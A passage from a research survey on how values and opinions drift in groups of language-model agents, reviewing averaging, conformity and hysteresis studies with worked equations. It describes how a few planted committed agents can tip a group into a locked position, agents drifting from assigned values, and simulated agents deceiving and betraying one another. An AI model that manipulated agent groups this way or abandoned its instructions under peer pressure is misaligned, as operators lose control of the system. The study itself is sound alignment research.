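The numbers are R² on the changes, and a negative value means the forecast was worse than always predicting the average change. The hidden anchor clearly helps only for Llama. The three models had anchors of similar strength, but Llama's lay much further outside the starting range (a median of 0.33, against 0.10 for the other two). Abedini and colleagues didn't test Llama, and a hidden anchor adds little for Qwen and gpt-oss, the families that both studies tested. Llama 3.1 also showed the strongest bias effect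 in Probine and colleagues' experiments. Some of the disagreement between the studies may therefore be due to one fairly old model.

Agents could also move outside their starting range by pooling evidence, without any hidden belief. Two doctors who separately lean towards the same diagnosis, for example, can reasonably both end up more confident than either was before they compared notes. But copies of one model reading the same symptoms have little independent evidence to share, so most of the confidence they gain this way would be unjustified. Llama's groups changed their answers the most and were right the least often, in 43% of runs compared with 57% for each of the other models.

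### Movement without any discussion

A model can fit a group's conversation well even if the conversation did not cause the agents' opinions to shift. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) checked for this in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* by also questioning agents that had no contact with peers. They gave ten agents short personas, with opinions on electric-car subsidies spread evenly from −0.8 to 0.8, and surveyed them in each of 20 rounds.

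The anchored rule best described three of the six models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-4.1. A pull towards one common position fitted Gemini 3.7 Flash best, and a pull towards the extremes fitted Claude Sonnet 5 best. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the leading equations fitted too similarly to tell which was best. From the initial opinions alone, the anchored rule predicted Opus 5's later opinions with a typical error of 0.13, compared with 0.35 for a forecast of no change. For Sonnet 5, the best equation's error was 0.24, only slightly below the no-change forecast's 0.26. On a second topic, the four-day working week, different equations fitted Gemini and Sonnet 5 best, so the best-fitting equation isn't a fixed property of the language model.

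A good fit to an averaging model can be misleading, as the results for Opus 5 show. The standard deviation of its agents' opinions fell from 0.47 to 0.16 with discussion and to 0.14 without it. The agents apparently moved towards a similar position by themselves. If that position is close to the group's starting average, fitting an equation only to the discussion will make this movement look like peer influence.

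Stronger personas, with five agents firmly on each side, produced a different result. Every agent that worked alone stayed on its assigned side, but some changed sides in discussion. The table shows how far the agents ended up from their starting opinions, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Model | Average movement alone | Average movement in discussion | Still on assigned side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
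| GPT-4.1 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.11 | 0.17 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.16 | 0.33 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 60% |

This is close to the comparison needed to tell whether ties between agents slow drift, and for four of the five models they did not. But the design can make groups appear to drift more. Half of the agents were instructed to disagree with the other half, so any compromise counts as drift, whereas agents with the same intended values could agree without changing their positions. Most of the figures also come from only three runs, and the agents working alone wrote no statements, so writing an argument may have caused some of the difference.

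### Distorted messages and one-sided persuasion

Averaging can also go wrong because agents have to put their positions into words. To isolate this problem, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, stored each agent's position as a number between 0 and 1 and updated it with a formula equivalent to the anchored rule. The language model only turned the number into a comment and turned other agents' comments back into numbers. The 20 agents discussed whether an invented town should expand its railway or keep its roads, a question on which no model should have had a strong opinion.

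With almost no anchor, every group reached agreement, and it should have done so near the starting average of 0.50. The results depended on the model:

| Model | Final position | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The GPT models exaggerated positions on both sides, so their errors mostly cancelled. Claude exaggerated only the case for roads, so a position of 0.35 came across as 0.24. Llama made every position sound more favourable to roads than it was. A small error in the same direction at every step acts as a shared push on the group, and nothing in these groups opposed it.

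In the anchored groups, stubborn agents held the two extremes and more flexible ones started in between. The agents stayed close to the positions the theory predicted (R² of 0.93 to 0.99), although the same models distorted their messages. This agrees with the earlier result that an anchor limits the effect of a steady push.

The agents' starting positions were strong anchors, however. By Akbar and colleagues' formula, a stubborn agent's starting position accounts for 83% of where it settles, and a flexible agent's for 23%. The messages it hears account for the rest. For the agents that Probine and colleagues studied, a comparable figure, the starting opinion's share of the total influence on an agent, is at most about 12%. Designers who want the protection of strong anchors will probably have to add them.

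Agents can also be easier to persuade in one direction than the other. In *Network Effects and Agreement Drift in LLM Debates* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026), 100 Llama 3.1 agents debated whether the Ship of Theseus is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. In each debate, one agent tried to persuade another. On a seven-point scale, the listener moved one point toward the persuader's position if it accepted the argument and one point away if it rejected it.

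Groups that began evenly split usually moved to agreement with the statement within 20 to 40 rounds. When agents with opposing views met, they were more likely to move towards the statement than away from it, which Cau and colleagues call agreement drift. They distinguish it from sycophancy, which means siding with whatever a user believes to win approval. Agents drift towards endorsing the statement whichever side starts with the majority, and they get no reward for complying. Agreement drift resembles the lopsided confidence that Hegselmann and Krause simulated.

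Unlike the bias term, agreement drift requires contact between agents. Agents could change their opinions only through debate, and when the two sides almost never met, their opinions stayed apart. A 70% majority that strongly disagreed with the statement remained dominant, so the lean towards agreement did not always determine the outcome. In a version with Gemma 3, agents leaned more strongly towards agreement. All the debates used the same statement and each setting was run only once, so the results can't separate a general readiness to agree from a preference for the statement's answer to the puzzle.

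### From stated opinions to lasting values

These measurements suggest that agents are weakly anchored to the opinions a prompt assigns them and strongly pulled towards their model's default opinions. Whether that pull is dangerous depends on the intended values. If they match the model's defaults, the pull acts as an anchor that brings straying agents back. If they differ, it moves the whole group away from the intended values, and averaging among copies of the model can't stop it. The coding agents that Saebo and colleagues told to favour speed over security may have moved for this reason. Combining several models in a group might cancel some of their biases, but most of these studies, including the one by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, ran each group on a single model.

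An opinion about car subsidies that comes from a one-sentence persona is also very different from a lasting value. The agents had nothing at stake and didn't act on their opinions, and nobody checked what they would say in a new conversation. An agent that returns to its model's usual opinion after a few rounds may have stopped following its persona.

The hidden anchor b is probably closer to a lasting value, and the most important question for value drift is whether it can move. The equations hold it fixed. Pokharel and Dantu compared hidden anchors from early and late rounds, but five rounds were too few to distinguish a moving anchor from noise.

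## How far agents' values move when they talk

In experiments, few agents drift over a series of conversations from the values they expressed at the start. But when an agent's peers all push the same way, its answers to questions about values move between a third and three fifths as far as its peers' answers do. These results seem to conflict mostly because the experiments measure different things.

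### Two ways to describe values

Most of these experiments borrow their measures from surveys of people. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorted human values into ten types, which Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, describe as a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, such as power and achievement, and opposite ones conflict, such as power and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare). The types form four groups:

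- self-transcendence: benevolence and universalism
- conservation: security, conformity and tradition
- self-enhancement: power and achievement
- openness to change: self-direction and stimulation

The tenth type, hedonism, falls between the last two groups, and researchers place it in either one. Schwartz's survey divides the ten types into 56 more specific values, such as honesty and wealth.

The World Values Survey interviews people in dozens of countries, and its *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) places societies on two axes. One runs from traditional values, which give religion a large role, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and having a say in decisions.

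### Failure at the start, little drift afterwards

Atif and colleagues built 1,238 personas from real respondents to the World Values Survey. Each persona had a demographic profile, a high, middle or low position on each axis, and a randomly chosen communication style. The personas held 3,895 conversations in pairs, about six per persona, on topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. After each conversation, each persona's memory gained a summary that included an estimate of how the talk had affected its values. A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, then judged which values each persona had expressed.

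On the strict measure, a persona expressed its assigned values only if it clearly leaned to the assigned side:

| Model | Expressed assigned values in first two conversations | Drifted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

Personas with a persuasive style had three to five times higher odds of failing at the start. Atif and colleagues suspect that the instruction to persuade triggers a generic way of arguing that the models learned in training. Demographic details also made failure more likely. In a smaller run with 82 personas that had values but no demographics, GPT-4o's success rate was 71% and Gemini's was 68%. When demographics were included, the models may have based a persona's values on its country, religion or job instead of the instruction.

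The drift figures are probably too low, because Atif and colleagues compared a persona's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two and averages only six conversations. The judge's agreement with two human annotators was also only 0.41, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so it could easily misjudge a few percent of personas in either direction. But the pull towards a model's own position would also produce low drift, because a persona that has moved to the model's usual values by its second conversation has little further to move.

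The share of moderate personas, those with middle positions on both axes, fell from 19.8% to 13.0% with GPT-4o, 7.7% with Gemini and 6.6% with Gemma. The share that was both traditional and survival-oriented rose from 10.3% to between 18.4% and 39.2%. These figures compare assigned values with final ones, so they include both early failure to match the assigned values and later drift during discussion. Early failure probably accounts for most of the change. With Gemini, the traditional and survival-oriented share rose by 27 percentage points, although only 3.9% of personas drifted. In the run without demographics, all moderate personas stayed moderate with GPT-4o.

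The experiment also had no control group of non-interacting agents, so even the small drift it found might have occurred if each persona had written essays alone for the same number of turns.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, compared agents before and after contact. They told five agents to answer as typical people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. Each agent first answered 223 World Values Survey questions alone, then answered them again after seeing the others' answers. The researchers measured diversity as the average distance between two agents' answers, from 0 (identical) to 100 (as far apart as possible). The majority answers of the real populations score 44.1. Before the agents saw each other's answers, groups that ran on a single model scored between 20.4 and 36.1, depending on which of 18 models they used.

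Seeing the other agents' answers reduced diversity in every group that Xu and colleagues tested, by 1.27 points on average, and no group recovered over five rounds. But a gap of at least eight points existed before the agents had any contact, so, as with the personas, most of the departure from the assigned values happened before they saw each other's answers.

The loss of diversity wasn't necessarily harmful either. After contact, the agents' answers generally moved slightly closer to the majority answers in their assigned countries. If those answers are the intended values, contact slightly reduced error. Averaging would have this effect if part of each answer were random. Xu and colleagues found that randomness alone produced distances of 7 to 15 points, so agents that become more alike may be losing noise as well as real differences.

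### How strongly agents respond to their peers' values

In the ValueFlow experiments, Liu and colleagues prompted some of an agent's peers to take an extreme position on one of Schwartz's 56 values. Each value has ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether everyone should have the same opportunities in society, and a judge model scores the answers from 0 (rejects the value) to 10 (endorses it). Repeating the test with different numbers of extreme peers gives a roughly straight line:

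agent's score = s × (peers' average score) + c

The slope s is the agent's susceptibility. At 0 it ignores its peers, and at 1 it moves as far as they do. The same line can also take the form

agent's score = s × (peers' average score) + (1 − s) × b

where b = c/(1 − s). This is an averaging rule with a pull towards a fixed position b, much like the one that fitted the opinion experiments. GPT-4o had an average susceptibility of 0.41, so its own fixed position had a weight of 0.59.

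GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.45) and Qwen3-8B (0.56) also fell between Llama 3.3 70B, the least susceptible model, and Gemma 3 27B, the most susceptible. All five models are fairly old. Their susceptibilities are much higher than the weights Probine and colleagues found for neighbours' opinions, probably because the ValueFlow agents had no earlier answer of their own to stick to and were prompted to examine the others' answers and give an updated one.

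Susceptibility varied more between values than between models. With Qwen3-8B, it was 1.05 for preserving one's public image and 0.99 for detachment from worldly concerns. Self-transcendence values averaged 0.45, and the other three groups about 0.61 each. This is mildly reassuring, because self-transcendence includes honesty, helpfulness and concern for others, which developers most want to preserve. But at a susceptibility of 0.45, an agent still moves about 4.5 points when its peers shift by ten.

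The peers' positions affected the agent more than their confidence did. For ten of the values, Liu and colleagues compared their usual prompts, in which peers took an extreme position on the value, with prompts that only told peers to sound sure of themselves. The agent's score varied over a range of 6.1 points when peers took an extreme position and 1.9 points when they only sounded confident, so about two thirds of the effect came from the position itself.

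Agents also responded more to peers who reached the same position from different backgrounds than to peers who gave nearly identical answers. This makes sense among people, since independent witnesses deserve more weight. But copies of one model with different job titles can sound independent while sharing the same bias, so it makes less sense for them.

#### From one agent to the whole group

If agents answer in layers, and each layer reads only the one before it, the line predicts that each layer multiplies a shift by the susceptibility, s. After five further layers, 90% of the shift remains at a susceptibility of 0.98, but only 7% at 0.59 and 0.2% at 0.28. Liu and colleagues tested one value at each of these levels. As predicted, the shift persisted for the most susceptible value and faded within the first few layers for the least susceptible one.

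They also disturbed a single agent and measured how far the final answers moved:

system susceptibility = (average change in the final agents' scores) / (change in the disturbed agent's score)

The result was 0.21 in a mesh, 0.16 in a chain, 0.13 in a star and 0.11 in a tree, so a ten-point change in one agent moved the final answers by one or two points. Disturbing a central agent had a larger effect, as the mathematics of hubs suggests. The effect was smaller if the disturbed agent also read many undisturbed peers, because their answers diluted the disturbance.

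In a more realistic test, however, a value given to one agent carried through to the other agents' writing. Three Qwen3-8B agents wrote opinion pieces in sequence: one planned the argument, one drafted it and one revised it. Liu and colleagues told only the planner to hold a particular value strongly, and another model scored how far each text endorsed that value, from 1 to 7. For detachment, the plan and the draft both scored 7.0 and the final text 6.9, compared with 3.0 at every stage without the instruction. For national security, all three scored 7.0, compared with 4.0.

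The shift barely faded because the drafter and reviser were asked to write up the plan, not to give their own views. Their values may not have changed at all, but the finished article was the same as if they had. An operator who relies on later agents to correct an earlier one therefore has to give them that job explicitly. The two values were also among the most susceptible, so shifts in other values might fade more.

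These large responses are compatible with the low drift in the personas' conversations. In ValueFlow, an agent answers immediately after reading peers who may all hold the same extreme position. ValueFlow doesn't test whether the agent keeps its new answer once the peers' messages are gone, so it measures influence rather than lasting drift. Atif and colleagues paired their personas at random across cultures, so successive partners often pushed in different directions, and they counted only changes large enough to move a persona between broad categories.

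### Whether mixed values keep a group steady

Huang and colleagues concluded that diversity makes a group's values more stable up to a point, but that extreme diversity makes them less stable. They ran groups of 4, 10 and 30 agents, all on Llama 3.1 70B. To give an agent its values, they had the model write a story about resolving an ethical dilemma and then reflect on what the story showed about its priorities. Some groups shared one of Schwartz's four broad orientations, some had a balanced mix, and control groups had no assigned values. The agents chatted freely for 25 rounds, answering a short values questionnaire every five rounds, and then each proposed two rules for their community.

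The paper doesn't report the questionnaire scores, so its evidence for greater stability is hard to assess. It mostly reports what the agents discussed, whom they talked to and which rules they wrote. Agents with assigned values had more focused conversations and proposed a wider range of rules. Almost 90% of the control groups' rules were about consensus and the common good, compared with 80% in the groups with assigned values. Another 16% of the latter groups' rules concerned individual rights and fair procedure.

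If agents only averaged their values, we would expect the opposite for individual agents. Suppose the importance each agent places on power is scored from 0 to 10. If everyone in a group starts at 10, averaging leaves them all there. If half start at 0 and half at 10, everyone moves five points to 5, so the members of the mixed group are much less stable even though its average stays the same.

A mixed group's average can also look stable when all its members are drifting. Suppose the language model pulls every agent halfway towards 5. In the group that started at 10, the average falls to 7.5. In the mixed group, the agents at 0 rise to 2.5 and those at 10 fall to 7.5, so the average stays at 5. Every agent in both groups has moved 2.5 points, but a study that tracked only group averages would wrongly conclude that diversity had kept the mixed group's values stable.

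Diversity can reduce drift only if the agents' errors differ, and giving agents different values doesn't ensure this. Copies of Llama with different personas still share Llama's biases, which averaging cannot remove. Running the agents on different models is more promising. Xu and colleagues scored all 1.89 million ways of assigning their 18 models to the five countries. The best mix matched the real populations' answers 1.5 points better than the best single model. That gain is small, and some of it is probably luck, since it comes from the best of so many combinations. The agents also answered alone, so the comparison doesn't show how mixed groups change when they talk.

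The agents' choice of partners could still explain the stability. In the groups where each agent had one main value, agents mostly talked to others with similar values and formed clusters with few links between them. An agent that hears mainly from agents like itself has little reason to change its values, as in the bounded confidence models.

### What happens when a community's values change

The effect of drift on a community depends on which value changes and in how many agents. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, studied this in CIVA, a simulated community of 25 agents running on GPT-4o. Each day, agents could work at one of three factories, where the workers split the output equally. They could also explore, send messages, give resources away or attack each other. Agents used up resources every day and died if they ran out. The researchers used prompts to strengthen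 or remove one of Schwartz's ten values in some or all of the agents.

Removing benevolence from every agent made the population collapse quickly. Strengthening power as a value kept the population low for a long time. Removing tradition led to a brief boom before the population settled.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how close each community was to collapse. They used daily changes in population to identify a high level to which the community tends to return and a lower threshold below which it tends to keep shrinking. The two were 19 agents apart in the unmodified community. Without benevolence the gap was 5.4, so a community that can look healthy could start to collapse after losing about six agents.

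The number of affected agents mattered too. The average population changed abruptly when about a quarter of the agents lacked benevolence, whereas for stronger power the abrupt change came at about three quarters. The benevolence threshold may not apply to drift spread by averaging. Zhang and colleagues varied how many agents lacked benevolence, while averaging can spread a drift from a few agents and leave every agent with slightly less of it. Their results don't show whether a community is worse off when a quarter of its agents have no benevolence or when every agent has lost a quarter of it.

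Values that seem good or bad in a single agent had mixed effects. Valuing power more strongly correlated with more betrayal and deception (0.87 for each), but also with more cooperation (0.67). Valuing benevolence more strongly correlated with more sycophancy (0.79). GPT-5 identified these behaviours from the agents' logs, so some of the pattern may reflect its judgement.

Because the researchers set the agents' values themselves, CIVA shows what happens after values change but not how likely they are to change. Food and work are also scarce in CIVA's world, which makes mutual help unusually important. Another model, from Mistral, produced similar patterns, but Zhang and colleagues warn that the exact thresholds depend on the model.

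### Adapting to others or choosing similar ones

Agents on open platforms can choose whom to follow and answer, so connected agents that resemble each other may have adapted to each other or may have already been similar when they connected. Only adaptation changes their values.

Chirper.ai is an X-like social network where language-model agents write all the posts. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 of its agents over about a year. They found clear evidence of sorting, with agents 1.91 times as likely to follow agents whose posts already resembled theirs.

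Agents also showed signs of adaptation. The similarity between connected agents grew about sixfold in a year, while agents' posts moved away from the backstories users had written for them. This similarity also grew among 4,805 agents with no backstory, so the growth didn't depend on agents with related backstories finding each other.

Connected agents could also have become more similar because every agent on the platform was changing in the same direction. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Chirper.ai ran its agents on a pool of different models, and any change to that pool during the year could have shifted all the agents' writing together. Over the same period, posts became easier for a detector to identify as AI-written. Hashemi and Macy think agents were reinforcing each other's style, but a change of models could have had the same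 effect. Agents could also unfollow each other, so the connections that lasted a year may have been between the most similar pairs. A comparison with unconnected agents over the same year would help to separate these explanations. Hashemi and Macy call their work descriptive and not causal.

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found almost no adaptation among agents on Moltbook, a larger network. They compared the earlier and later halves of each agent's posts. Most agents' content changed only modestly, in different directions, and was as likely to move away from the platform's average as towards it. In terms of values, this looks like independent rather than shared drift.

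The researchers then tested whether agents responded to approval. If an agent learns from votes, its next ten posts should resemble its recent popular posts more than its unpopular ones. The posts showed no such pattern, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. The last test compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no closer to the one it had commented on, and random posts from the same day gave much the same result.

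This last test could miss a small lasting influence. An agent may comment on a post because it happens to be writing about the same subject that day. When it returns to its usual subjects, its posts will become less similar to that post, which could hide the influence. Li and colleagues also studied only the platform's early period, whereas the growth on Chirper.ai took months and involved agents that followed each other.

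Both studies measure what agents write about, which is at best a rough guide to their values. An agent that starts posting about cats may care about honesty as much as before, and one can become more willing to cut corners while still posting about software. The agents also had little reason to use what they read. Other agents, which reportedly shared exploits on a message board in July 2026, had a practical use for each other's posts, so the lack of adaptation on Moltbook may not carry over to agents that work together.

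The evidence for sorting is stronger, and sorting can affect drift even if no agent adapts. Like a confidence threshold, it separates drifted agents from those that could correct them, so the drift spreads less but lasts longer.

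## Following the majority: how a group locks in a position, good or bad

When agents average their values, a steady push moves the whole group a little further at every step. A group whose agents choose between two positions by looking at the majority can absorb a small push almost completely, but switch sides all at once under a slightly larger one. The side it ends up on depends on both where it started and what its members prefer.

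### Fifty agents and two opinions

De Marzo and colleagues showed this with groups of 50 agents that all ran on the same language model. Each agent supported one of two opposed opinions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. At each step, the software picked an agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the other 49 agents' opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent replied with only the opinion. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political and a few harmless, such as cats and dogs.

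The state of such a group is a single number:

m = (agents supporting the first opinion − agents supporting the second) / all agents

It is 1 or −1 when everyone agrees and 0 when the group is evenly split.

One pair was "gender self-identification" against "biological sex classification". Groups running on Gemma 3 27B consistently settled on self-identification when they started from an even split. When 70% of the agents started with biological sex classification (m = −0.4), some runs settled on that position and others on self-identification. When 90% did, nearly every run settled on biological sex classification.

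This didn't happen with every pair or every model. Gemma groups always came back to renewable energy, however many agents began with fossil fuels, and Llama 3.1 8B groups always came back to gender self-identification.

### How an agent responds to the majority

To explain the difference, De Marzo and colleagues measured how often a single agent chose the first opinion at each value of m. For almost all models and pairs, the results fitted the same S-shaped curve:

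P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1. The conformity strength β sets how sharply the agent's choice responds to the majority it sees. At β = 0, the agent chooses at random. The individual bias h is positive if the agent prefers the first opinion. At m = −h, the bias and the majority cancel out, so the agent is equally likely to choose either opinion. For an agent with a bias of 0.1, this happens when 55% of its peers oppose its preferred opinion.

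The curve is easier to interpret in terms of odds:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = 2β(m + h)

Each additional peer on one side changes the log-odds by the same amount. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent chooses its preferred opinion 60% of the time when its peers are evenly split, 94% of the time when 80% of them share it, and 12% of the time when 80% oppose it.

The same curve appears in the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet, where each atom points up or down and tends to line up with the average of all the others. An outside magnetic field, which corresponds to h, also pulls on each atom, and β corresponds to the inverse of the temperature. The match is close because each agent in the experiment sees the whole group, so only the overall split matters, as in the model. A cold enough magnet can stay magnetised against a weak outside field, and a group of agents with a strong enough tendency to conform can likewise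 keep its majority position against a weak bias toward the other one.

### When a group can stay locked

The boundary between groups that lock and groups that return follows from the curve. Count the first opinion as 1 and the second as −1. The agent that updates has an expected new opinion of 2P(m) − 1, which is tanh[β(m + h)], and its old opinion was m on average. Each update therefore changes the group's state by an average of

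(tanh[β(m + h)] − m) / N

where N is the number of agents. The group comes to rest where

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

On a graph, these resting points are where the S-curve crosses a straight line of slope 1. If β is 1 or less, the curve is never steeper than the line, so they cross only once, on the side the agents prefer, and the group always ends up there. If β is above 1 and the bias is small, they cross three times. The two outer crossings are stable. The middle one is a dividing point, and the group moves away from it in whichever direction it is displaced. The outer crossing on the side the agents don't prefer is metastable, meaning the group stays there for a long time despite its members' own leanings.

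A larger bias shifts the curve until the metastable crossing and the dividing point merge and disappear. Just before they do, the curve only touches the line, so its slope there is 1. The slope of tanh[β(m + h)] is β(1 − tanh²[β(m + h)]), and at a crossing tanh[β(m + h)] equals m. This gives

β(1 − m²) = 1, so |m| = √(1 − 1/β)

Putting this back into the resting condition and solving for h gives the boundary:

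|h| = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. A group with a smaller bias than this can stay locked against its own leaning.

For β = 2, the boundary is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27, so a group with a bias of 0.1 is inside it. Its resting points are at m = 0.97 and m = −0.93, and the dividing point is at −0.20. If clearly more than 60% of the agents start with the opinion they don't prefer, the group will usually end up with about 96% supporting that opinion. A group with a bias of 0.4 is outside the boundary. Even if all its members start with the opinion they don't prefer, the first one to update has an 8% chance of switching, compared with 3% at a bias of 0.1. Each switch makes the next more likely, and nearly everyone ends up with the preferred opinion.

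Stronger conformity can keep a group in its position against stronger opposing leanings. The strongest leaning the group can withstand is 0.14 when conformity strength β is 1.5, 0.43 when β is 3 and 0.61 when β is 5.

Any finite group eventually escapes a locked position by chance, but this can take a very long time. In the model, with β = 2 and a bias of 0.1, a locked group of ten takes about 90 rounds on average to escape, and a group of 50 takes roughly 50,000. Each round has as many updates as there are agents.

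De Marzo and colleagues tested the boundary on 20 random pairs for each model. They ran ten simulations of each pair, with 95% of the agents starting against their leaning. The boundary correctly separated the pairs that stayed locked from those that returned. More than 60% of all pairs fell in the metastable region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini, the study's version of ChatGPT. The researchers chose the list of pairs, so these percentages don't give the probability that a working group will lock. Even when a pair is in the region, a group locks in a bad position only if enough agents start there.

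The researchers expect the problem to get worse as models improve, because the larger model in a family tends to follow the majority more closely. The evidence is thin. The effect was pronounced in only one of the three families they compared, and GPT-5 mini had half of Gemini's share.

### Staying switched after the pressure ends

A single committed agent would eventually bring a group of unanchored agents that average their positions around to its own. A group that follows the majority can resist a few committed agents indefinitely, but it adopts their position once their number passes a tipping point.

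De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification to a Gemma group of 50. The group switched to that position and kept it after the added agents were removed. When they instead added 225 agents committed to non-renewable energy, the group returned to supporting renewable energy as soon as those agents left. The first pair of positions was inside the metastable region, and the second was outside it.

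Physicists call this dependence on past pressure hysteresis. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* quotes De Marzo as saying that reversing the conditions behind such a shift "does not simply undo it". With β = 2 and a bias of 0.1, the equations predict that about 15 committed agents will tip a group of 50 against its leaning. Removing those 15 afterwards changes almost nothing. Bringing the group back takes only about six agents committed to its original position, because the members' own leanings now help. For some pairs in the study, adversarial agents making up less than 10% of the group were enough to tip it.

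The researchers also varied the number of committed agents gradually, from 30 on one side through none to 30 on the other, and back. The group switched at a different point in each direction, close to where the theory predicted. This is weaker evidence than the removal test, because the group had only 50 steps to settle at each level. If a step means one agent's update, as it does elsewhere in the study, each agent answered about once before the number changed. A slow group would then switch late in both directions even if it had only one resting point at each level.

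Because of hysteresis, an operator who watches only the agents' answers could also miss drift in their individual biases until shortly before the group switches position. Suppose a group with β = 2 has settled on the intended position, and its members' bias slowly moves from 0.1 in favour of that position to 0.25 against it, perhaps because of what they have been reading. The share of agents supporting the intended position falls only from 99% to 90%. Once the bias against it passes 0.27, almost the whole group switches.

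### The same pull in both directions

Conformity pulls a straying agent back to the majority's position, whether that position is good or bad. In the example with β = 2 and a bias of 0.1, an agent facing an even split picks the opinion it doesn't prefer 40% of the time. That figure falls to about 1% in a group that has settled on the preferred opinion and rises to about 96% in a group locked on the other one.

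If the even split stands in for an agent working alone, conformity reduces the average error as long as fewer than about 41% of groups lock on the wrong side. If all 50 agents first answered independently, 60% of them would typically start on the preferred side, and only a few percent of groups would lock on the wrong one. Majority-following therefore strongly limits drift in a group whose members start from their own judgement. It becomes dangerous when something gives many agents the same bad start, such as a mistaken shared document or a set of planted agents.

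In the study, "misaligned" means opposed to the group's own preference, which is the opinion it settles on from a balanced start. A group that locks on tea when its model prefers coffee counts as misaligned. That preference may not match human values or the operator's wishes. If the model's own leaning is the problem, locking can protect against it, while averaging does not. Saebo and colleagues' coding agents, which drifted from speed towards security, might have held to their instructions in a group that started with a large majority for speed, provided the bias was inside the boundary.

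The agents in the study also had no memory, so the locked position existed only in the list of opinions that each of them read. Without the list, an agent would presumably follow its own leaning again. So the group's position drifted without a lasting change in any agent's values. This suggests that an operator could correct the drift by asking every agent to answer once without seeing the others, then letting the group continue from those answers.

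### Models that follow the majority less

Working agents usually have more information than a list of names and opinions. De Marzo and colleagues' agents saw no arguments and no record of their own last answer, and they ran with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. Five rewordings of the prompt preserved the S-shape but changed β and h enough to move some pairs across the boundary.

Some models barely conform even when the question has no topic. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed agents on a grid, showed each one its four neighbours' yes or no answers, and asked which answer it would like to have. In all three small models tested, bias toward one answer far outweighed conformity. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) imply that an agent would answer yes about 94% of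 the time even if all four neighbours said no. Such a group agrees because its members share a preference for a word, so their agreement is no better evidence than one agent's answer. De Marzo and colleagues also found weak conformity in Llama 3.1 8B.

Conformity varied by model family in debates too. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) fitted a similar equation to groups that had to assign tasks to a man or a woman. DeepSeek conformed most, and the GPT models conformed weakly or even moved away from the majority. In a more realistic test, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents built stock portfolios together. At low temperatures, they settled within a round or two on portfolios heavy in American shares. Higher temperatures weakened this effect. De Marzo and colleagues found that temperature made little difference, but they tried only values from 0.1 to 0.5, while Okawa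 went up to 1.5.

Okawa also found that groups mixing GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek agreed less strongly on a biased choice than groups running on only one of them. Mixing models probably can't remove the problem, since De Marzo and colleagues found that most models lean the same way on most pairs.

### Harder questions and confident agents

Agents can follow a wrong majority even when a question has a clear answer, which should give them a strong leaning towards it. In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) showed an agent pictures and asked which of two colours matched a third, after it had read the answers of up to ten other participants. They used only pictures that the model always got right on its own. When all the other participants answered wrongly, some models followed them almost every time.

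Conformity rose steeply as the colours became harder to tell apart (a rank correlation of 0.97 for Qwen2.5 32B). The model's confidence in the right answer had no significant effect on conformity once the researchers accounted for difficulty. On the S-curve, a hard question behaves like one with a small bias, but an operator can't estimate that bias from how sure an agent sounds. Matching colours is very different from weighing values, but if the same pattern holds, groups will lock in a position more easily on difficult dilemmas than on clear cases.

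Dissent reduced conformity markedly when a fifth of the participants gave the right answer, and almost eliminated it when half did. The S-curve predicts the second result, since only an agent's own leaning affects its choice when the group is evenly split.

Agents also conformed more to participants from their own group, even when the group was just an arbitrary letter. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with conformity of 13.3% to an unlabeled majority, 16.4% to a majority from the agent's own group and 4.2% to one from another group. Agents that an operator presents as one team may therefore lock in a position more easily than the same agents presented as strangers.

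### Agents that can see their own last answer

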